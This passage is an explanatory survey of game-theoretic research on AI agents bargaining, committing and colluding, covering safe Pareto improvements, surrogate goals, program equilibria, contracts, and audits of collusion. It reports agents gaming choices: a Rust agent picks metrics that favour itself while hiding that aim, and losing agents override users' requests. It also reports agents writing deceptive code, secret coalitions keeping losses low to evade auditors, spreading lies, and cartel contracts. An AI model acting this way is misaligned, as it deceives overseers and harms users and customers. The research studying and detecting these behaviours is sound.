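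In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language. This resembles Clifton's proposal to replace a war with a simulated one, since a single backend in one language is hard to divide. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and let the Rust agent take over the codebase, abandoning what their users had asked for.

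Whether the losing agents served their users depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative was a fight that left the backend unusable, conceding did their users little harm and spared them further damage. But the agents could have stopped and asked the users, as agents did in many other truces. A user may want Go because the company's programmers know it, and a performance test wouldn't measure that. The losing agents had good reason to stop fighting, but the choice of language belonged to the users, who had asked for a migration. The outcome counts as a truce because the agents agreed to the tournament, so a high truce rate doesn't show that users were well represented.

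### Making conflict cheaper without encouraging it

If agents will sometimes fail to agree, their principals may want to reduce the damage. Suppose the two companies arrange that whenever both agents insist, both trucks go to a backup bay across town, worth 1 to each company. Failure now does less damage, but the agents have less reason to avoid it. Insisting and yielding both earn 1 against an agent that insists, while insisting earns 3 and yielding earns 2 against an agent that yields. Insisting is now weakly dominant, meaning it never earns less than yielding and sometimes earns more. If both agents insist, each company gets 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expected before the backup bay existed. If the backup bay were worth slightly more than 1, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

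Suppose each company also instructs its agent to treat the backup bay as worth 0, the same as not unloading. The agents then face the same choice as before, and in the mixed equilibrium each still insists half the time. The four outcomes are equally likely and give each company 1, 3, 1 and 2, an average of 1.75.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 and called it a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to how delegates play that leaves no principal worse off, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done. This holds even if the agents would not have played the mixed equilibrium that the 1.75 depends on. If A's agent would always have insisted and B's would always have yielded, nothing changes, and if they would have clashed, both companies gain.

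The companies therefore don't have to agree on how their agents would have played. This matters because, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, principals may have no idea how their agents would play, may have conflicting forecasts, or may lie about their forecasts to get a better deal. If each company expects its own agent to win the early slot, each expects 3 and will refuse an equal split, but both can still accept the backup bay.

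### What the agents have to do for this to work

The argument assumes that delegates play equivalent games the same way. Two games are equivalent, or isomorphic, if you can turn the first into the second by renaming the actions and changing each player's payoffs from v to mv + b, with m positive. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the assumption formally for games without strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that always earn less than some alternative. The assumption is reasonable for agents that calculate equilibria, but a language model may react to a game's wording as well as its payoffs.

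The instruction must also be credible, because each company gains by secretly breaking it. Suppose A tells its agent the truth about the backup bay, and the agent always insists. If B's agent still insists half the time, A gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2 on average instead of 1.75. B gets 1 whatever its agent does, which is less than the 1.5 it expected without the scheme. A company should therefore accept the scheme only if it can check the other company's instructions.

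Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games avoid this problem because the players don't have to pretend that payoffs are lower than they are. Each player secretly writes down a token action, and the players have already committed to real actions and payments that depend on what both wrote. In one example, two players of Chicken each get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose to concede without being paid, but the large total makes side payments possible. With those payments, the players can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

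| Token outcome for a player | Original payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 | −2 |
| Swerves while the other dares | 1 | 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 | 4 |
| Dares while the other swerves | 5 | 5 |

No payoff falls, and the new game is equivalent to the old one. In both games, each player dares one time in six in the mixed equilibrium.

This works only if conflict remains bad. When both players write "dare", they get −2 each on average, instead of the 3 each they would get if both swerved. One way to reach −2 is a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both really dare. If the players removed that risk altogether, they would have more reason to write "dare", just as the agents at the loading bay had more reason to insist once they knew about the backup bay.

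For the loading bay itself, payments between the companies can't produce a safe improvement. In every outcome except conflict, the companies already share 4, the highest possible total, so one can gain only if the other loses. The payoffs 1, 2 and 3 must therefore stay the same, and any change of the form mv + b that keeps those three the same also keeps the conflict payoff at 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose adding an outside bettor. The companies would share the bay whatever their agents wrote. If both agents wrote "insist", the companies would pay the bettor their combined gain of 4, so each would end with 0. After any other result, the companies would pay each other whatever was needed to match the payoffs in the original table. A bettor who expects both agents to insist a quarter of the time should pay 1 for this contract. Splitting that payment evenly raises each company's expected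 payoff from 1.5 to 2, the highest average that both can have.

The contract works like insurance in reverse, since the companies receive a fixed sum and pay the bettor if their agents clash. Because the bettor profits from clashes, it must be unable to influence the agents. The companies must also sell the contract before committing to any strategy, because a promise to be aggressive would raise its price. They mustn't learn the price until the agents have played, because it would reveal the bettor's forecast and might change how the agents play.

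Sauerberg and Oesterheld also looked for safe improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments offered improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Payoffs in real disputes aren't random, so these results compare the methods but don't predict how often companies could use them.

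### Choosing among several improvements

The companies may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. After a clash, they could go to the backup bay, share the main bay or give one company the early slot, and each company would want that slot for itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised that this creates a new bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this problem harder, because money can shift the gains from one player to the other.

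DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing. If both are willing to renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept. The programs then choose an efficient outcome that is on both lists, or play their defaults if the lists don't overlap.

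Each program can adjust its list of outcomes to the other's list. Without this ability, a program that lists a modest outcome in case its partner accepts nothing better for it might miss a better deal with a partner that would accept one, because the programs might choose the modest outcome from those on both lists.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players lose nothing by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee each of them a minimum, defined as the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. At the loading bay, each company's minimum is 1, the same as its payoff from the backup bay. If one company accepts its minimum, the other gets no more than it would have got by yielding, so it has no reason to remove better deals from its own list.

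The proof assumes that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate, and that each player's beliefs about the other's program are fixed. In practice, a company might choose a more aggressive default because it knows renegotiation will soften a clash. If both companies did this and always insisted, each would get the guaranteed 1, which is again less than the 1.5 it expected when a clash left it with nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that players do no better than the minimum in some equilibria. They leave open what happens when players move in turn or have private information, in which case a willingness to renegotiate might reveal weakness.

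### Surrogate goals against threats

The instruction about the backup bay makes each agent dislike something more than its principal does. Tobias Baumann proposed a similar defence against threats, called surrogate goals, in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

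Bob could instead commit never to give in, but that would leave Alice worse off and might conflict with a commitment of hers. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to estimate how likely she was to threaten him. A surrogate goal leaves her position unchanged and doesn't require that estimate.

The surrogate goal could fail in several ways. Alice must believe that Bob's agent really cares about the burned money. Even if she does, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat and may still threaten the advertisements. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but that would raise the risk of harm from people who ignore the surrogate goal.

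A surrogate goal might also invite more threats. Clifton notes that people who carry out threats sometimes face retaliation or legal action. A fraudster who fears a lawsuit for spreading false rumours about a restaurant could burn money instead without that risk. The harmless threat therefore has to be as risky and as expensive to carry out as the original. Otherwise Bob's agent will face more threats and give in more often.

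### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues report what they believe are the first experiments with surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money, and tested whether a model gave in to both equally often. They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer both threats alike;
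- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation;
- the same procedure with a model trained to do the translating.

Each of the procedure's three steps runs in a separate context, so the model that responds is not told that the real threat was harmless. If it were told, it might infer that its user had nothing to lose and refuse more often.

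Fine-tuning matched the responses best and the three-step procedure came close, while the simple prompt did much worse with every model tested. This suggests that telling a language model to treat two situations alike isn't enough to make it do so. Whether it does depends on how the principal implements the instruction, so the principal should test the implementation before relying on it.

The researchers also tested the models in 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A surrogate goal shouldn't make an agent try harder to save the money in these cases. The three-step procedure changed the models' decisions by roughly 1% to 5%, the simple prompt by a little over 5% when the models could reason first, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3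 Opus much worse at some of them, mostly because the model refused to answer more often.

Before running their tests, Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to correct two problems with the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the two responses match trivially. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones.

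The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. More importantly, no agent was making the threats. The experiment shows that a model can respond to two written threats in nearly the same way, but not that a real opponent would believe this, choose the harmless threat or refrain from making more threats. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with each kind of threat, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

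### Improvements at someone else's expense

A safe Pareto improvement protects only the principals included in the game. In the two-seller market, where both sellers would otherwise price low, a binding agreement to price high raises each seller's payoff from 4 to 6. This agreement meets the definition of a safe Pareto improvement for the sellers, but it is also a cartel that makes their customers pay higher prices.

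*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses a broader idea, the safe improvement, which is a change of game whose outcome is always better by some chosen ranking, even if nobody can predict which equilibrium the players will reach. The ranking doesn't have to be the players' own, so a regulator comparing market rules could include the customers' payoffs. If the regulator ranked outcomes by everyone's total payoff, it would reject the sellers' agreement, because the customers lose more than the sellers gain.

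## Commitments, contracts and mediators between agents

A safe Pareto improvement works only if each principal can rely on how the other's agent will play. Researchers have designed several ways for agents to rely on each other even when they meet only once and can't punish each other later. An agent can reveal its code, leave its decision to a third party, or sign a contract that penalizes cheating. Any of these would also let the two shops keep prices high on a day when they would otherwise compete.

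### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two shops each submit a computer program to choose their price for one day, and each program receives the other's source code before setting the price. If neither shop can do better by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium, a term the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

The simplest cooperative program, mentioned earlier, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both shops submit it, each earns 6. A shop that submits anything else faces a low price from its rival and earns at most 4. High prices are therefore an equilibrium even though the shops meet only once, however patient they are. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general result, a folk theorem for programs, which shows that conditional programs can sustain in one encounter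 the range of outcomes that usually requires a repeated game.

One extra space in the code is enough to break an exact match. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds whose AI systems would cooperate if they could, but whose code differs because each fund supports its own local causes.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both did this, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes about 100 runs on average. Every earlier simulation then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A shop that always charged the low price against this program would meet a high price 1% of the time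 and earn 0.01 × 7 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.03, which is less than 6.

This works however the other program is written, but with a third player the simulations can multiply without end. Each program then has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares the result to a hydra.

Other researchers have designed a program that searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so no other program can exploit it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though what each is trying to prove about the other depends on the other's own search.

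The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X. Here, X is "both programs cooperate". If X had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, it can also prove X. Both programs then find that proof and cooperate.

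Now consider a friendlier-looking program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, because the argument above works equally well with "defect" in place of "cooperate". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also settled an open question by showing that when this program plays against the more guarded one, the friendlier program cooperates and the guarded one defects.

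### Whether language models can use each other's code

A language model's decisions depend on billions of numerical weights, which another agent can't read as it would read a short program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that the programs could be prompts, which people write and models interpret. Prompts are easy to read, but a model may respond differently to the same prompt. The other agent also has to know that the prompt it read is the one in use.

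Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write ordinary Python programs instead. They first showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that used randomness, such as Oesterheld's. This test was also easier than predicting how a program treats another program that reads its code.

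Agents running on Kimi K2, an open model, then wrote programs to play the game for ten rounds and rewrote them nine times, each time after seeing their opponent's previous program. The first versions inspected the opponent's code the most, and later versions relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler, often ending as variants of tit for tat. Because the game was repeated, much of the cooperation may have come from repetition rather than from reading code.

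Some agents were instructed to deceive when it benefited them, and they wrote programs to mislead any agent that read them. They didn't earn much more than their opponents. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which types that earned more became more common, the population could settle on either honest cooperators or deceivers, depending on the initial mix. Showing code to other agents therefore did not by itself eliminate deception.

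### How much agents need to know about each other

Agents in a real market would rarely see each other's full code, but they might know that they share a base model. Duclaux and colleagues simulated partial knowledge using eight small programs that played the prisoner's dilemma, with mutual cooperation standing for collusion. Each program received a probability for each possible opponent. It cooperated if the total probability of facing a program it would cooperate with was above a threshold, which the researchers called its caution. The researchers varied transparency from 0, where a program learned nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learned exactly which program it faced.

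Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the critical transparency was 0.14 when the clues came from the programs' behaviour and 0.07 when they came from their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only under complete transparency.

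Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if each agent can always change its action without changing what the other sees, letting agents read each other's programs adds no stable outcomes to the original game. An operator could therefore try to prevent this kind of collusion by limiting what agents can see of each other's programs. These results come from toy programs, so no one knows how much language models would have to see of each other for this collusion to become possible. Sellers could still collude by watching each other's prices.

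### Leaving the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the two shops can use a mediator that charges the high price for both if both delegate, and the low price for the delegating shop if only one does.

If B delegates, A earns 6 by delegating and at most 4 by setting its own price. If B sets its own price, the mediator charges the low price for A, which is A's best response. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone and sometimes better. Neither shop has to read the other's code or pay the other.

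The shops need to trust the mediator to follow its plan, and the mediator must be able to verify which shops have delegated. Language-model agents can meet these conditions fairly easily, because delegating just means letting another piece of software set the price. A pricing service that both shops use could be such a mediator, which is one reason California's law on common pricing algorithms targets shared software.

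### Contracts with payments

A contract leaves each agent free to act but changes what its actions earn. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent proposes a contract specifying payments that depend on what the agents do, and it takes effect only if every other agent accepts. The agents then play, and the software adjusts their rewards according to the contract.

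In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose the agents can sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5. Both then get −1.5 when only one defects. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (−1 instead of −1.5) or defects (−1.5 instead of −2). Both agents also prefer to sign, since they expect −2 without the contract and −1 with it.

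Allowing agents to give each other gifts doesn't produce cooperation, because a selfish agent has no reason to give once the other has cooperated. A promise to pay has to be binding before the agents act, and it generally has to be mutual. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that players' independent promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

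Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can see everything that happens and one of them can propose any contract, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the agents' total reward, even where cooperation would otherwise leave someone worse off. In one simulated game, cars lose time by holding back for an ambulance, and the ambulance can pay them to do so. But the proposer can keep the whole gain, because the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can propose contracts.

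The experiments tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total reward for every group size, while agents that trained separately or could only give gifts did much worse. Standard training worked poorly in a harder game, where agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. The agents could not tell which contracts were worth signing until they had learned how to act under them.

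The researchers therefore split training into two parts. For the first nine-tenths of training, the agents played under random contracts and learned what each contract was worth. They then learned to propose and accept contracts. With this method, groups in the three more complex games did at least as well as a single controller directing every agent, except in one two-agent game where there was little conflict to resolve.

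These agents could not break a contract, because the software changed their rewards directly. Outside a simulation, someone has to observe what the agents did and move the money. The parties also need lasting identities, so that an owner can't avoid a payment by abandoning the agent that owes it. Each agent also needs authority to bind its principal. Language-model agents can write and sign contracts, but people or institutions have to provide the enforcement, identities and authority.

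### Language models with mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared these devices using six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played four social dilemmas in every combination and were told to maximise their own points. For mediators and contracts, each agent first proposed a design, and the agents then voted on which to use. An agent could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

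The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation where models that earned more became more common.

| Device | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' dealings with others | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
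| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, nearly all of these devices can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Contracts may have done best because they left the agents little to work out after signing. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agent did. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to mediators even when it was in their interest.

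Contracts also moved money between the principals. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation alone would give it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. A principal whose agent negotiates badly could therefore get little of the gain from cooperation.

The selection results are good news only if people want the agents to cooperate. Among pricing agents, the same selection pressure would favour those that sign and keep cartel contracts. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion, but their games include no customers whom collusion could harm. The games also use neutral labels for the actions, which don't indicate whether cooperating means protecting a fishery or fixing prices. Running the same games with both descriptions would show whether models that refuse to fix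 prices in conversation also refuse to sign a price-fixing contract.

### A contract that enforces a cartel

Suppose the two shops sign a contract under which a seller that undercuts the other pays it 4. The sellers' payoffs become:

| | B high | B low |
|---|---|---|
| A high | 6, 6 | 5, 3 |
| A low | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If B charges the high price, A earns 6 by matching it and 7 − 4 = 3 by undercutting. If B charges the low price, A earns 1 + 4 = 5 by charging the high price and 4 by matching it. The high price is now better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Each seller expects 4 without the contract and 6 with it, so both sign. Their customers' payoff falls from 10 to 2.

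Christoffersen and colleagues used the same kind of contract to solve the prisoner's dilemma. Their theorem guarantees the highest total payoff for the agents in the game, which here is 12 for the sellers instead of 8. The contract is also stronger than the threats that usually hold a cartel together. The sellers don't need to be patient, and they don't need to trust each other, because each does better by choosing the high price whatever the other does. If both comply, neither pays the other, so an investigator looking for suspicious payments will find none.

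The cartel depends on the contract being enforced. Courts generally won't enforce an agreement to fix prices, so the sellers would need a private arrangement, such as deposits held by a third party or an automatic program. A regulator that can find and close such arrangements can make the contract unenforceable. Closing them wouldn't stop two shops whose programs read each other's code, since those shops need no payments.

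### Giving customers a veto

In the design by Christoffersen and colleagues, any agent in the game can veto a contract. If an agent representing the customers were in the game, it would reject the cartel contract. The theorem would then apply to the sellers and customers together, and their highest total, 18, comes from low prices.

However, a veto only protects customers from being worse off than they would be without the contract. Suppose the sellers already keep prices high by threatening to punish undercutting, so customers get 2. Seller A could propose that both sellers charge the low price if the customers pay 8. The customers would keep 10 − 8 = 2, seller B would receive 2 to bring it back to 6, and A would end up with 10. Nobody would be worse off than before, so nobody would have a reason to veto. If the customers' agent made the proposal instead, it could pay each seller 2 and leave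 the customers with 6, so the right to propose a contract can be worth more than the right to reject one.

Someone would also have to decide who gets a veto. The delivery firm that lost trade when two rivals shared vans would have vetoed the sharing, which may have helped customers. Consulting affected parties without giving them a veto would avoid this problem, but the sellers could ignore their views.

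Researchers have tested vetoes and votes only among the players. In the experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues and by Tewolde and colleagues, no one outside the game stood to lose from a contract, so the results don't show whether a veto for outsiders would prevent collusion.

### Publishing contracts

Requiring all contracts to be public would expose the simplest cartels. A clause that fines a seller for undercutting is direct evidence of an agreement, and investigators usually lack such evidence when agents arrive at high prices by watching each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar case for agents that act through code, since regulators and security teams can inspect and test a program before it runs.

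Programs may be much harder to judge than contracts. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics, most of it written by AI agents, to establish what their eight small programs do when paired with each other. The outcome of two pairings still depends on an unsolved problem in logic. A regulator could run the programs together in simpler cases, but would also have to confirm that the published version is the one in use.

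Publishing a program also lets rival sellers read it and write programs that cooperate with it. In the simulations of partial knowledge, more transparency made collusion easier to sustain. Filing programs with an overseer who keeps them from other sellers would be safer. None of the experiments described here included an overseer, so it is unclear how many harmful commitments one would catch.

### Limiting what agents can contract on

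A marketplace could allow contracts about delivery or quality but forbid any that depend on price. The sellers could get around this by agreeing that whichever sells more pays 4 to the other. A seller that undercuts its rival will usually sell more, so this contract penalizes undercutting almost as effectively as one that mentions prices.

A limit on the size of payments is harder to evade. Let t be the payment from an undercutter to its rival. Undercutting a high price earns 7 − t, while matching it earns 6, so any t of at least 1 makes high prices an equilibrium even for a single day. If t is above 3, the high price earns more whatever the rival does. The limit would therefore have to be below 1. Even a payment of 0.5 would help a cartel that meets every day, because it reduces the discount factor needed to sustain high prices from 1/3 to (7 − 0.5 − 6)/(7 − 0.5 − 4) = 1/5.

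A limit that low would also prevent the two fishing fleets with the same payoffs from using a contract to protect their lake. The marketplace would have to set different limits for different activities, which requires knowing in advance where cooperation is harmful.

Christoffersen and colleagues restricted their agents' contracts. In the river game, for example, agents could agree only on a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. The researchers did this to make learning manageable, and they chose terms they knew would help the group. They also suggest limiting payments so that the proposer can't take the whole gain, though this might reduce total welfare somewhat. They did not test whether agents could use the permitted terms to cause harm.

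### Allowing commitments only through a supervised institution

A regulator could require agents to make their commitments through an institution that examines each one, instead of writing general limits. If the institution approved only contracts that don't reduce everyone's combined payoff, it would reject the shops' contract but could approve the fishing fleets'. The institution could also run the only permitted mediator under the same rule.

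The institution would need to estimate what outsiders gain or lose, but the sellers who know most about the market have a reason to mislead it. It would also have to review commitments quickly enough for agents that trade all day. A language model could help read them, but the deceptive programs that agents wrote in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study show that some agents will write commitments to mislead the reviewer.

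The closest experiment is the Cournot market described earlier, in which a program fined firms that showed signs of dividing the products between themselves, but it punished conduct afterwards and did not approve commitments in advance. Tests of language models with mediators also come close, but the agents designed the mediators themselves and nobody supervised the designs.

Supervision covers only the commitments that agents make through the institution. It can control payments fairly well if the institution holds the money, but it has less power over principals who privately show each other their agents' prompts. Patient sellers who can see each other's prices don't need a commitment device, since the threat of a price war is enough to keep their prices high. Supervising contracts would therefore protect customers most in markets where sellers meet rarely, care little about future profits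 or can't see when a rival has undercut them.

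## Measuring collusion from actions, messages and internal activations

To punish or prevent collusion, people first have to recognise it, and agents' messages can mislead them. Two agents may plan in writing to cheat a third and then not do it, or they may cheat it without mentioning it in their messages. Researchers have therefore also looked for evidence in agents' actions and in the models' internal activations.

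### Scoring what agents do

The profit-gain index compares sellers' profits with the competitive level, but agents that work on one team have no such level. *Colosseum*, the auditing framework by Nakamura and colleagues, instead uses tasks in which the team's payoff is a sum, F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …, where x lists every agent's choice and each term depends on some of those choices. An auditor can then calculate what the payoff would have been if an agent had chosen differently, without running the agents again.

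A coalition of two or more agents colludes if its choices lower the team's objective F by at least Δ compared with normal operation, meaning F(x*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ. Here x̃ is what the agents chose and x* is the best possible set of choices. In practice, x* is whatever the agents choose when nobody colludes.

A second score, the coalition advantage, shows which agents lose out. It is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's, where regret is the measure used earlier to audit pricing algorithms.

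For example, suppose agents A, B and C each pick one of four work tickets, worth 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent receives the value of its ticket if no other agent picks the same one, and nothing otherwise. A and B are the suspected coalition.

| What happens | A | B | C | Total | Loss to team | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B mislead C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
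| A and B agree to take the best two | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B both pick the best ticket | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | −3 |

When A and B falsely tell C that the ticket worth 3 has gone, C takes the one worth 1. C could have earned 2 more, while A and B could not have earned more, so the coalition advantage is 2 − 0 = 2.

If A and B just agree to take the best two tickets, both scores are 0 because the team loses nothing and C has no better ticket left to choose. An operator who only wants the work done may not mind this, but if C worked for another company, its principal would.

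The largest loss comes from the clash over the best ticket, which may have resulted from a bad plan between A and B or from no plan. An auditor therefore can't tell collusion from clumsiness by the team's loss alone, and also needs to know what the agents wrote.

### Planned and enacted collusion

Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the agents' conversations and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. They averaged its answers to three versions of the question. When three people rated 36 of the conversations, the model agreed with their consensus about as well as a single person did.

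With both scores, an auditor can distinguish three cases. Agents that plan to collude and then do it are colluding directly. Agents that plan it but choose ordinary actions show what Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents whose actions favour the coalition without any incriminating messages show hidden collusion.

To see how often agents collude without encouragement, the researchers ran nineteen models on a team task, first with one public channel and then with an added private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They called any collusion that followed "unprompted". In a further condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

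| Change from public channel only | Private channel added | Pair also told to maximise its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |

The paper offers only thin evidence for its abstract's conclusion that most models tend to collude when given a private channel. Any rise above zero counted as support, so a channel with no effect would have produced a rise in nine or ten models by chance, and the researchers found eleven. Across all the models, the coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may not have risen at all. The judge's score did rise, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). An appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion mainly as something agents attempt in their messages.

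GPT-4.1 mini is a possible exception. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 across 50 runs, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers chose this model for more runs because it had shown a large effect in the first ten, and they call the result exploratory.

Agents instructed to collude didn't always succeed. Pairs of Kimi K2 agents planned together but gained little, even when the researchers let them choose their tasks first. They didn't take the better tasks available. Simply telling them to maximise the pair's reward gave them a larger advantage than telling them to deceive and manipulate the other agents.

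### Whether a private channel suggests collusion

Nakamura and colleagues presented the private channel to the agents in the same way as the public one, without hinting that they should collude. But the private channel also let two agents exchange more messages, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

The judge may also have counted ordinary teamwork as collusion. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking, suggests another for the partner, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" One version of the judge's scale gives 2 points for "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation", so a few such messages could explain an average rise of half a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose, wrote longer and more cooperative messages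 than Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score did not.

The private channel seems to have encouraged agents to coordinate, but it is unclear whether it encouraged them to collude. A simple check would be to give two agents an extra channel that everyone can read. If the judge's score rose as much as before, secrecy would not explain the increase.

### Coalition goals, persuasion and network shape

A coalition's goal and its members' roles affected how much harm it did. In a simulated hospital, one agent controlled supplies and the others ran departments. Coalitions that included the supply agent could secretly pursue their own reward while keeping the hospital's overall regret near its normal level, at 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who looked only for a loss to the team would have missed them. When these coalitions aimed to do damage regardless of their own losses, overall regret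 rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions made up only of departments usually achieved less because they had fewer ways to affect the other agents.

The evidence on persuasion is weaker than the paper suggests. Colluders tried giving seemingly helpful advice, claiming authority, and trading favours. Nakamura and colleagues report that at least one tactic reduced the colluders' regret in eight of nine combinations of model and network. But each combination has four results, one for each tactic and one without persuasion. If the tactics had no effect, each result would be equally likely to be the lowest, so at least one tactic would appear to help in about seven of nine combinations by chance. On the raw averages, regret fell in only 13 of 27 cases. In the worst case, it nearly tripled because both colluders went for the same task.

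The shape of the network mattered more when colluders spread lies. When several agents repeated the false claim that another agent was away all week, belief in it grew roughly in proportion to the number of liars. The lies distorted agents' beliefs more than they harmed the meeting schedule. When each liar told a different lie, belief often stayed low in networks where every agent could reach every other in one or two steps, because honest agents could check the claims with each other. Showing all agents a record of who was available cut acceptance of false claims from 8 of 40 cases to none.

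In a separate test, the researchers told pairs of GPT-5.4 Mini agents to collude and had a monitor post any suspicious private messages on the public board. This also reduced the coalition advantage, from 3.80 to 0.42. A monitor can therefore disrupt a coalition if it can read the private channel, but an operator may not know that the channel exists.

### Offering agents a secret tool

Zeng and Rudzicz studied whether agents will accept a means of colluding in the first place. They used the bluffing game mentioned earlier and a text version of the river game from the experiments on contracts. During a game, an agent was offered one of two tools, a private channel or a set of secret hints. If it accepted, it named a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without a penalty.

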